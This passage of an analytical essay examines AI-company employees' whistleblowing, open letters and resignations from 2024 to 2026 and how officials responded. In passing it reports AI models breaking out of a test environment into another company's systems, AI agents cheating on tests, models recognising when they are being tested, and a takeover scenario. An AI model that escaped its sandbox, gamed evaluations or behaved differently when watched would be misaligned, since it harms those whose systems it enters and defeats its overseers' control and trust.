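| No contracts against risk-related criticism | Bans contracts that block protected reports, but not other limits on criticism | Would stop contracts from waiving the right to report |
| Anonymous way to raise concerns | Large developers must run one inside the company | No provision |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public | No provision | No provision |
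| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | No provision | No provision |

The federal bill can fairly be credited to the dispute over exit contracts, because Grassley gave such contracts as his reason for it and had questioned OpenAI about them the year before. That places the 2024 departures on the third step of the scale of official response. The case for the fourth step, law, is weaker because state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already proposed whistleblower protections in February 2024, two months before Kokotajlo resigned. Those protections were in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The departures probably made the protections easier to defend when Wiener tried again, but the text of SB 53 does not mention the departures.

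Both measures have gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the federal bill could leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, as well as employees who report breaches of state AI law. After OpenAI fired safety researchers in autumn 2026, Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Karl Koch, one of the bill's analysts, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings exposed the danger of relying on self-regulation.

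### Why a complaint about contracts went further

The extinction statement led to speeches by heads of government, but no bill or law can be traced to it. The complaint about OpenAI's contracts went further, partly because officials could check it by reading the contracts. Kokotajlo also made an accusation that was much harder to check. He told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed the new version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied this at the time, and outsiders could not verify the accusation without the companies' records.

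Legislators also had a model to follow, because the United States already protects whistleblowers in many industries. Grassley's office described his bill as a merger of existing AI and whistleblower law. A senator can support protecting people who report dangers without deciding how much to slow AI development, for which companies, or what to do about China.

The proposal could also appeal to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Dean Ball, a well-known critic of SB 1047, discussed rules of this kind with Kokotajlo in Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Companies also had little to say against the proposal in public after OpenAI apologised for its contracts.

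A whistleblower law helps only if an employee notices a danger and reports it, and an official then acts. Kokotajlo's experience suggests that it could still change some people's decisions. He said on the podcast that making it legal to warn the government would matter to some people, even without protection from retaliation, because he had worried so much about breaking the law. SB 53 affects companies' work most through its requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Those requirements respond more to general warnings about catastrophe than to the dispute over exit agreements, so general warnings may deserve more credit for the law than a search for direct references would suggest.

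### The refusal and *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it was their best guess, at each point, of what was most likely to happen next. A whistleblower plays a large part in the scenario, getting the government's attention by revealing that a company is pressing ahead with AI systems that do not share human goals.

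Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario, but he referred to Kokotajlo only as an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast. There is little public evidence that officials took the forecast more seriously because its author had been willing to lose his shares. The refusal probably helped indirectly by making him known to journalists. TIME's profile of him begins with it, and the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him about it at length.

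Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity for good when he left in 2026 before any of his shares had vested, whereas Kokotajlo expected to lose his equity but did not. Neither man's willingness to give up equity shows that he can predict when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo's 2024 forecast gave even odds of AGI by 2027, so readers can soon compare it with events.

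## The July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies

On 28 July 2026, 867 named employees of AI companies and 267 anonymous ones signed *Pacing the Frontier*. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, was the only person then working at an AI company to sign the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by name. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the 2026 statement within a day. Unlike the 2024 letter, *Pacing the Frontier* contains no complaint about the signers' employers, and its one request is addressed to the US government.

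### A request for tools

The signers wanted the government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", research that AI systems carry out to produce better AI. They argued that society might need more time if such research got out of control. Competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has yet built the means to coordinate a slowdown among all of them.

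The statement doesn't describe the tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed to research on whether outsiders can exactly reproduce a model's internal calculations, which might help inspectors check what a data centre is running. He also relayed the policy commentator Tim Fist's objection that the signers had neither specified any intervention nor offered evidence that would convince lawmakers of the danger, but Mowshowitz thought trying to do so would have been a serious mistake.

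The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Some journalists missed this. A CNN story, which ABC7 ran as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), began by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. An official who read only that opening would have thought the signers wanted much more than they had asked for.

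Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement, according to Notebookcheck. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* says only that they supported it.

### Who signed, and what share of staff

The statement had 1,134 signatures on the day of publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It had 1,290 by 30 July, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave the count as 1,324 on 2 August. Five days of heavy publicity therefore added only 190 names, or 17 percent. Reporters were still writing "more than 1,300" in September, so most signatories probably signed before the public had heard of the statement.

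Some signers had previously taken other positions. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 without voicing concern, signed as head of Safe Superintelligence. Dean Ball, who had criticised California's first attempt at an AI safety law, signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Their signatures should count for more under Lohmann's reasoning about crowds. Robert O'Callahan, the Google engineer who had explained in 2023 why he signed the pause letter, also signed the July statement.

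The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that akrolsmir made on the first day lists 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz thought Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence. That evening Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided slightly later counts by each company's staff count on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduced the results.

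| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which may also have picked up mentions in the signers' comments. LinkedIn depends on people to update their own profiles, and some staff have none. The error for Anthropic seems small, since dividing by the 5,300 employees it had around the time of its November listing gives 10.3 percent. The figure for Google is the least reliable because its denominator appears to cover only DeepMind, while the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security executive in its cloud business. If so, DeepMind's own rate is below 1.9 percent, and the rate for all of Google is far lower.

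The percentages also do not measure how many researchers are worried. The denominators include recruiters, salespeople and lawyers, few of whom work on the AI systems, although some signed. Mowshowitz suspected that the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, and observed that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people had signed. Many employees may never have been asked to sign, so the nine in ten people at Anthropic who did not sign cannot all be assumed to have considered the statement and rejected it.

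### When the employer agrees

ABC7 reported that OpenAI hoped to contribute to US government-led work on pacing and that Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement" across the field. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, but Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) credits OpenAI researchers rather than the company.

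An employer's endorsement removes most of the risk of signing, so unconcerned employees have less reason not to sign. Suppose that at a company whose leaders keep quiet, gravely concerned employees sign with probability 0.10 and unconcerned ones with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 10, and a signature raises an observer's estimate of the probability that the signer is gravely concerned from 0.30 to 0.81. If an endorsement raises the two signing probabilities to 0.15 and 0.05, more employees sign, but the ratio falls to 3 and a signature raises the observer's estimate from 0.30 to only 0.56.

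These probabilities are invented, but the share of signers who stayed anonymous gives some idea of how much risk people saw in signing. In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse the US military's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Engadget reported that about half of the letter's more than 450 signers withheld their names. Under a quarter of the July signers did. This gap is what one would expect if people found it safer to agree with their managers than to confront them, although the two groups also worked at different companies. Nearly 400 of the February signers worked at Google, while almost half of the July signers worked at Anthropic.

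Meta's signers took a greater risk than Anthropic's. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported. An ordinary engineer's signature at Meta is therefore probably better evidence of concern than one at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed. First-day signers at every company signed before the companies publicly endorsed the statement, so they may have expected more trouble than later signers, although those at OpenAI may have known that their company approved.

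Anthropic's low signing rate makes it unlikely that pressure from managers explains most of the signatures. Even if 70 percent of its staff were not gravely concerned, and all its signatures came from that group, only 14 percent of the group would have signed. Many more would presumably have signed if managers had made refusal awkward.

Critics attacked the executives' sincerity more than the engineers'. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "They could just stop". Others accused the large companies of seeking rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) also reported an accusation of moral posturing from someone at Google DeepMind. Vie McCoy of OpenAI replied that the signers wanted the government to do something the companies could not do alone.

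Sinofsky's objection is weak against a junior engineer, who can't stop a company by leaving it. It is stronger against Dario Amodei, who could slow Anthropic down but might only hand the lead to a rival. An executive who wanted to keep building and look responsible would give the same explanation, so Amodei's signature is weak evidence of his motives. The AI Daily Brief argued that co-founders and chief scientists had the standing to offer something more definite, such as a date, a coalition or draft criteria for slowing down.

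### How much a thousand people will sign

Mowshowitz called the statement "masterfully worded" and placed it on the Pareto frontier between strength and support, meaning that the drafters could not have made it stronger without losing signers, or gained signers without making it weaker. He singled out their decisions to ask for preparation instead of immediate action, to write "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and not to spell out the danger of extinction. As with the 2023 extinction statement, people who disagreed about the odds of catastrophe could sign the same text.

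Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, went through the statement clause by clause and found it "decent by the standards of 2024". He disliked the opening, which said that AI could greatly improve the future but that this "is not guaranteed". He argued that engineers who expected a bridge to collapse would not begin by praising its effect on commuting. He also thought the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean dealing with models that break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's had just done, while many signers would be thinking of machines that displace humanity. In his view, better security and oversight would do nothing to restrain a system that was rapidly improving itself.

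Soares proposed a replacement sentence saying that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with it but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signers. He accepted that the text was deliberately ambiguous. Soares welcomed the plain statement that companies might soon automate AI research and the clear request for help.

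The disagreement is partly about what the list is for. A statement's wording sets a threshold of concern, and the number of signatures shows roughly how many people meet it. If 300 employees of a company would sign a mild text and 40 of them would also sign Soares's, the mild text would produce a long list that doesn't distinguish the 40. Soares's text would identify them but miss the other 260, and a politician might conclude from so short a list that hardly anyone at the company was worried.

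When *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signers, 76 of them had added personal comments, which show some of what the common text leaves out. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and the need to slow it, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future. On social media, by contrast, Ball wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, and McCoy opposed stopping. All four had signed the same request. A comment takes little more effort than a signature, but it is more informative because people who disagree would write different comments. About 94 percent of signers left none, so readers know only that they accepted the mild text.

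### Schulman's reason for signing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate as automated research speeds up progress. This reason does not depend on his signature proving his sincerity. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had also wanted to establish common knowledge, but about how many experts took the danger seriously.

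Suppose two companies would each slow down if the other did, but each believes the other would race ahead. Both race, although they would prefer not to. Private doubts among their staff don't help, because neither company can see the other's doubts. If the chief scientists of both sign the same public text, each learns that the other sees a need for coordination, and each knows that the other has learned this about them.

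This can work even when signers give up nothing. People who want a joint slowdown have reason to say so, because others may then join them, and people who don't want one usually have little reason to pretend they do. A company that hoped to trick its rivals into slowing down while it carried on would be an exception. Its executives would sign too, so companies would need a way to check on one another before relying on any agreement.

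A signature also shows less than the example requires. The signers agreed that the tools should exist, but a person can agree with that and never want to use them. The four employers with the most signers are all American, so the list could not reassure anyone about Chinese developers. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government became involved.

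### Washington's reply

Altman was in Washington that week for reasons other than the letter. The day the letter appeared, the mtslive newsletter *7/28* listed his planned meetings with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Mark Warner. He was going to preview OpenAI's next model, GPT-6, and discuss the July break-in and an executive order on testing models before release. His main subject was the new model. Axios reported that he also raised pacing with White House officials, and that he wanted the government to control the tools for it and decide whether to use them.

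The administration was also finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. President Donald Trump had ordered this work on 2 June, with a deadline of 1 August, so the letter can't have prompted it. Mowshowitz thought the drafters had included the words "building on work already underway" to tie their request to this policy and make it easier for the White House to accept. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework, which was still confidential. The signers had asked for an international effort rather than a confidential American review process, and the administration had previously argued that international governance of AI would hamper the United States in competing with China.

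Representative Josh Gottheimer declared his support for the letter on 4 August. Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, linked the letter to a proposed "kill-switch" bill, according to The Next Web. State legislators seem to have paid more attention to events than to the letter. On 3 September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), which opened with reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies.

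Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether the letter could influence officials. One, who occasionally speaks to policymakers, wrote that policymakers know they can't judge the subject themselves, so credible public signals help them justify acting. Another expected the letter to fail because the United States was unwilling to give international bodies control over a military technology. The second reader thought employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023.

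### From a request to proposed limits

Managers responded more than officials did, but some of their actions had other causes. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training partly in response to employees' concerns. But Altman said the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause, and his remarks came out on the same day as the letter, so the break-in is the likelier cause of OpenAI's pause. By 28 August, OpenAI was training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

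The letter's influence is easier to see in what the companies' leaders wrote afterwards. In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the signers, endorsed both voluntary slowing and binding rules. Amodei soon adopted the phrase "pacing the frontier" and proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, as FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes.

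In November Pachocki suggested a way to measure what companies would be pacing. Before any other training, a language model learns to predict text, assigning a probability *p* to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens that actually come next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8, or a loss of about 2.08, means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. Companies could agree on a value and promise not to go below it until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

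Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage. In an essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies could loosen these limits as their safeguards improved. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (covered in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

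Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and another signer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also explained that loss alone would make a poor limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable in that stage, and would have an incentive to. He thought companies could also game the measure.

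Publishing these figures was a greater sacrifice than signing the statement, because a company can't take information back from its rivals. That makes it better evidence of concern, though a steadily falling loss may also impress investors, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The exchange resembles the one Schulman had hoped for, in which one company discloses something and a competitor does the same. It also partly answers the complaint that executives had offered nothing definite. But these were still proposals, and neither company had accepted a limit that would stop it from training a model.

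The letter appears to have influenced companies more than governments. Two companies endorsed it at once, and within about four months their leaders were using its vocabulary to debate how to measure and limit capabilities. Kaplan used its name in his title. It is less clear how much of this the letter caused, because Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and some of the letter's most senior signers were among those who made the later proposals. They may have signed because they already intended to pursue the idea. The letter probably helped by showing them that their counterparts elsewhere would listen.

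Gottheimer and Lieu mentioned *Pacing the Frontier* publicly, which is the first step on the scale of official response. Altman's meetings don't count as the second step, because he had planned them for other reasons. Lieu also used the letter to support a bill, but that would count as the third step only if the letter had led to the bill.

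## The resignations from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. His announcement drew more than 100 million views within days, and dozens of members of Congress called for action. Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI in February. Both explained their decisions publicly, but officials took little notice. All three gave up jobs at leading AI companies, so resigning does not explain why Coxon got a much larger response.

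### Two resignations in February

Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched ways to reduce the risks of AI. The American Bazaar reported that he had a doctorate in machine learning from Oxford and had worked at the company since August 2023. In his letter of 9 February, he warned that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had often seen, at Anthropic and elsewhere, how hard it is for people to act on their values, but he gave no decision, product or incident as an example. He planned to take a degree in poetry and devote himself to "courageous speech".

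Sharma left Anthropic after 30 months. On the common four-year schedule, he would have earned about 62 percent of his first grant of shares and forfeited the rest, though his actual terms are not public. He was not moving to a rival that might replace the lost shares, so his departure is fairly good evidence that he was unhappy with the work. It is weaker evidence that he feared AI in particular, because he wanted to write poetry and might have left any demanding job to do it.

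Hitzig, an economist and poet, left OpenAI after about two years, in the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay explaining her decision, she argued that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising built on those confidences could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's published rules, but she feared that the income would later tempt the company to break them. She suggested alternatives, such as using revenue from business customers to pay for free access.

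Hitzig probably kept the shares that had vested over two years and lost the rest, but she too has published no figures. Her resignation is evidence of concern about a business model, but it is almost no help in estimating how many people at OpenAI fear a catastrophe.

Neither resignation seems to have led to a bill, a hearing or a formal inquiry. Sharma's letter was too vague to give legislators anything to investigate, but Hitzig's essay discussed advertising in chatbots, which a regulator could write rules for. Vagueness alone therefore doesn't explain why officials said so little in February.

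### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics, spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026, attracted by its reputation for safety. According to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September.

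In his best-known sentence, he said that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which is a claim about his colleagues' views. He also gave his own forecast, telling the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by To Vima, that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He expected the danger to come from systems that improve themselves until they are capable enough to refuse commands.

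His third claim was that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Yet the next day he told an interviewer that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). The two remarks are compatible if he thought taking part in the race was itself irresponsible. He called Anthropic's safety work earnest, but he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He predicted that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead.

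Coxon therefore did not accuse Anthropic of specific misconduct, and the word "whistleblower" in Mills's headline fits him only loosely. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo had complained about an OpenAI contract that senators could read, whereas Coxon asked people to accept a judgement about where competition would lead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also urged researchers who stayed to use the moment to "call for different conditions".

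### The cost of leaving in September

Coxon says he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. If Anthropic had promised him $4 million in shares over four years (an invented figure, since his grant is not public), staying two more months, until November, would have earned him an eighth of that, or $500,000. Anthropic was already preparing to list on the stock exchange, and its shares began trading on 19 November, soon after his first instalment was due. Someone who was bored or exhausted, but not alarmed, would probably have waited, so the timing of his resignation is stronger evidence of concern than the resignation alone.

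Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those from Google, had worked at their companies for years, and Mills presumed that their shares had vested. Coxon gave up his whole Anthropic grant. He also said he was leaving the industry, which meant giving up the salary and shares that another AI company would have offered him.

He still owns shares in OpenAI, however. He spent most of his three years in the industry there, so those shares may have made the loss at Anthropic easier to bear. But a researcher with the same OpenAI shares who was not alarmed would still have had a reason to wait until November.

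### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Coxon had described what his colleagues believed, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He estimated the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the reply.

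Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps in the next few years. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo.

Hubinger and Coxon were talking about different periods. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate ran to 2036. A person can put the risk above 10 percent over ten years and well below that over four. paddo's summary obscures this difference by giving Hubinger's figure as a risk "this decade". Marks's "next few years" is closer to what Coxon wrote.

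These replies are good evidence that Coxon had not invented his colleagues' fears. They do not show how common the fears are, since Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees and those who disagreed had less reason to reply. Employees also risked fairly little by saying that AI is dangerous, because Anthropic's chief executive says it too. Hubinger took a greater risk when he admitted, about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, that the company had no plan. His admission is more useful to officials than his percentage, because they can ask the company to produce a plan.

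Hubinger and Coxon both thought the danger was grave, but only Coxon left. According to Stanciuc, Coxon had argued that researchers who see the danger keep working because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Hubinger presumably thinks he can do more good by working on the problem from inside. Whether someone resigns therefore depends on what they think staying can achieve as well as on how worried they are, so ranking the two men's concern by their willingness to quit could put them in the wrong order.

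### Doubts about Coxon

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* raised doubts about Coxon because he had been at Anthropic for only a few months, had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting anything, and had revealed no secrets. All three points are true, but they matter less than they may seem to.

Coxon told Mills that he had spent four months at Anthropic. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report that Fortune carried, made his time there look much longer with a headline that referred to "3 years of working at the lab". The article itself correctly divides the three years between two companies. A few months is a short time to judge how Anthropic behaves under pressure, and Coxon did not claim to have caught it cutting corners. His remarks about the models depend less on his time at one company. He said, for example, that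 models know when people are testing them and think about it, and that this is now an everyday fact of working with them.

ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher, but his own first post and the Wall Street Journal both say he trained new models. That experience qualifies him to judge how fast models are improving. He has less expertise in whether methods for controlling them will work, so Hubinger's statement should count for more on that question.

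The Wall Street Journal's article supports the complaint about publicity, because it includes an interview with Coxon and ran as the news broke. Interviews with Axios, Wired and TIME followed, and on 13 September he appeared on ABC's Sunday politics programme. He evidently planned to reach a large audience. But someone who sincerely believed that everyone was in danger would want a large audience as much as a self-promoter would, so the planning is poor evidence either way. He told Wired that he might next write independent commentary or work for an organisation that audits AI companies. His new fame will help him do either, a benefit to weigh against the shares he lost.

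Some sceptics think that warnings about AI are a form of advertising, because they make the products sound powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt and pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which is correct if his account of his vesting is accurate. But he also had shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing to sell shares to the public. If frightening claims attract investors to AI companies in general, Coxon could profit. If they drive investors away or bring in strict rules, he will lose money. He had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which makes promoting its shares an unlikely motive.

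Coxon acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets. Company leaders had been saying for years that AI might cause human extinction, and three chief executives had signed a statement about it in 2023. His post was news because he resigned and because so many people saw it.

### Why this resignation spread

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the evening of 9 September, and paddo put the total at 169 million four days later. According to Lichtenberg, Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views and Sharma's letter about 1 million. These figures can count the same person several times, though Huamani wrote that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight".

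Mills's article disclosed that Coxon had left before his shares vested, and reported that the post already had more than 115 million views. Neither his first post nor the Wall Street Journal's account of his departure mentioned the shares, so most of those early viewers were reacting to what he said and where he had worked, without knowing what leaving had cost him.

Coxon told Wired that it was "basically a question of timing". In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's computer systems, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar failures soon afterwards. Readers in September could connect his warning with something that had happened, while Sharma had written five months before these disclosures. In the days before Coxon's post, OpenAI had released a model that the company's president said might qualify as artificial general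 intelligence, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence.

Lichtenberg emphasised a different change in the public mood, the turn against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In February and March 2026, opinion had moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 77 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. This may have made people readier to believe bad things about AI companies. But someone who objects to a data centre over electricity bills does not necessarily fear extinction, and Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and benefited little from the change.

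Chance probably mattered as well. Lichtenberg described research on information cascades, in which people copy a visible crowd instead of relying on their own judgement. An early boost from a few large accounts can start a cascade, so two similar posts can end up with very different audiences. Regardless of timing, Coxon's post also benefited from being short and making one alarming claim, which his colleagues promptly confirmed. Sharma's letter raised several crises at once, so a reader would have struggled to pick out his accusation and repeat it.

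### What Congress did

Politicians from both US parties reacted within two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida said that Congress needed a special session on AI. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action by 11 September. Most were Democrats, and a handful were Republicans. Solender wrote that Coxon had "kicked off the frenzy".

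The members did not agree on a remedy. Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch", a way for people to shut an AI system down. Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce his ban on superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had sponsored the kill-switch bill with Lieu, wanted "prudent policymaking" that would let AI flourish. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's post with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the debate behind one piece of legislation. That is hard to reconcile with Solender's report the day before that lawmakers still had "concepts of a plan".

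Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Lieu had privately suggested the same thing to House Democratic leaders. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support, but some members complained that it would take work away from existing committees. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether to create one if his party won the House in November.

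The highest-ranking Democrat on one committee thought Coxon was wrong, and told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. The lawmaker still supported the select committee, because it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI in depth. A member's support for the select committee therefore does not prove that Coxon had persuaded them.

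That week Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also began an inquiry into the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026), the inquiry also covered wider allegations about the risks of AI, to which Coxon had just added.

President Donald Trump took the opposite view, calling the fears about AI a "hoax" in a social media post on 14 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that on 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" the technology and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win overall. He had already described AI as a race with China on 4 September, before Coxon resigned, so the warning did not visibly change his mind.

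On 16 September ten representatives, three of them Republicans, published a letter to Jeffries and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. They asked the House to immediately take up legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency, and argued that the country could not rely on companies' own testing and the incidents they chose to report. Johnson had scheduled a narrow bill about data centres and had given no sign of planning anything broader. He then cancelled the last day of votes, and the House went into recess until after the midterm elections.

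Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity, and pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Both spoke under their own names in favour of outlawing what their employers were trying to build, which took more nerve than signing a statement their employers had endorsed. Fortune reported that the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

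The response most clearly directed at Coxon himself came from Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, who asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies. The council was considering a package of AI bills, and Menin had called for whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

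### Where the proposals stood in December

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had not become law by early December, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. By then Casar had turned to a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. He called it a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported in November 2026 (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*). Sanders kept to the full proposal, declaring AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again demanding a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported in December 2026 (*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

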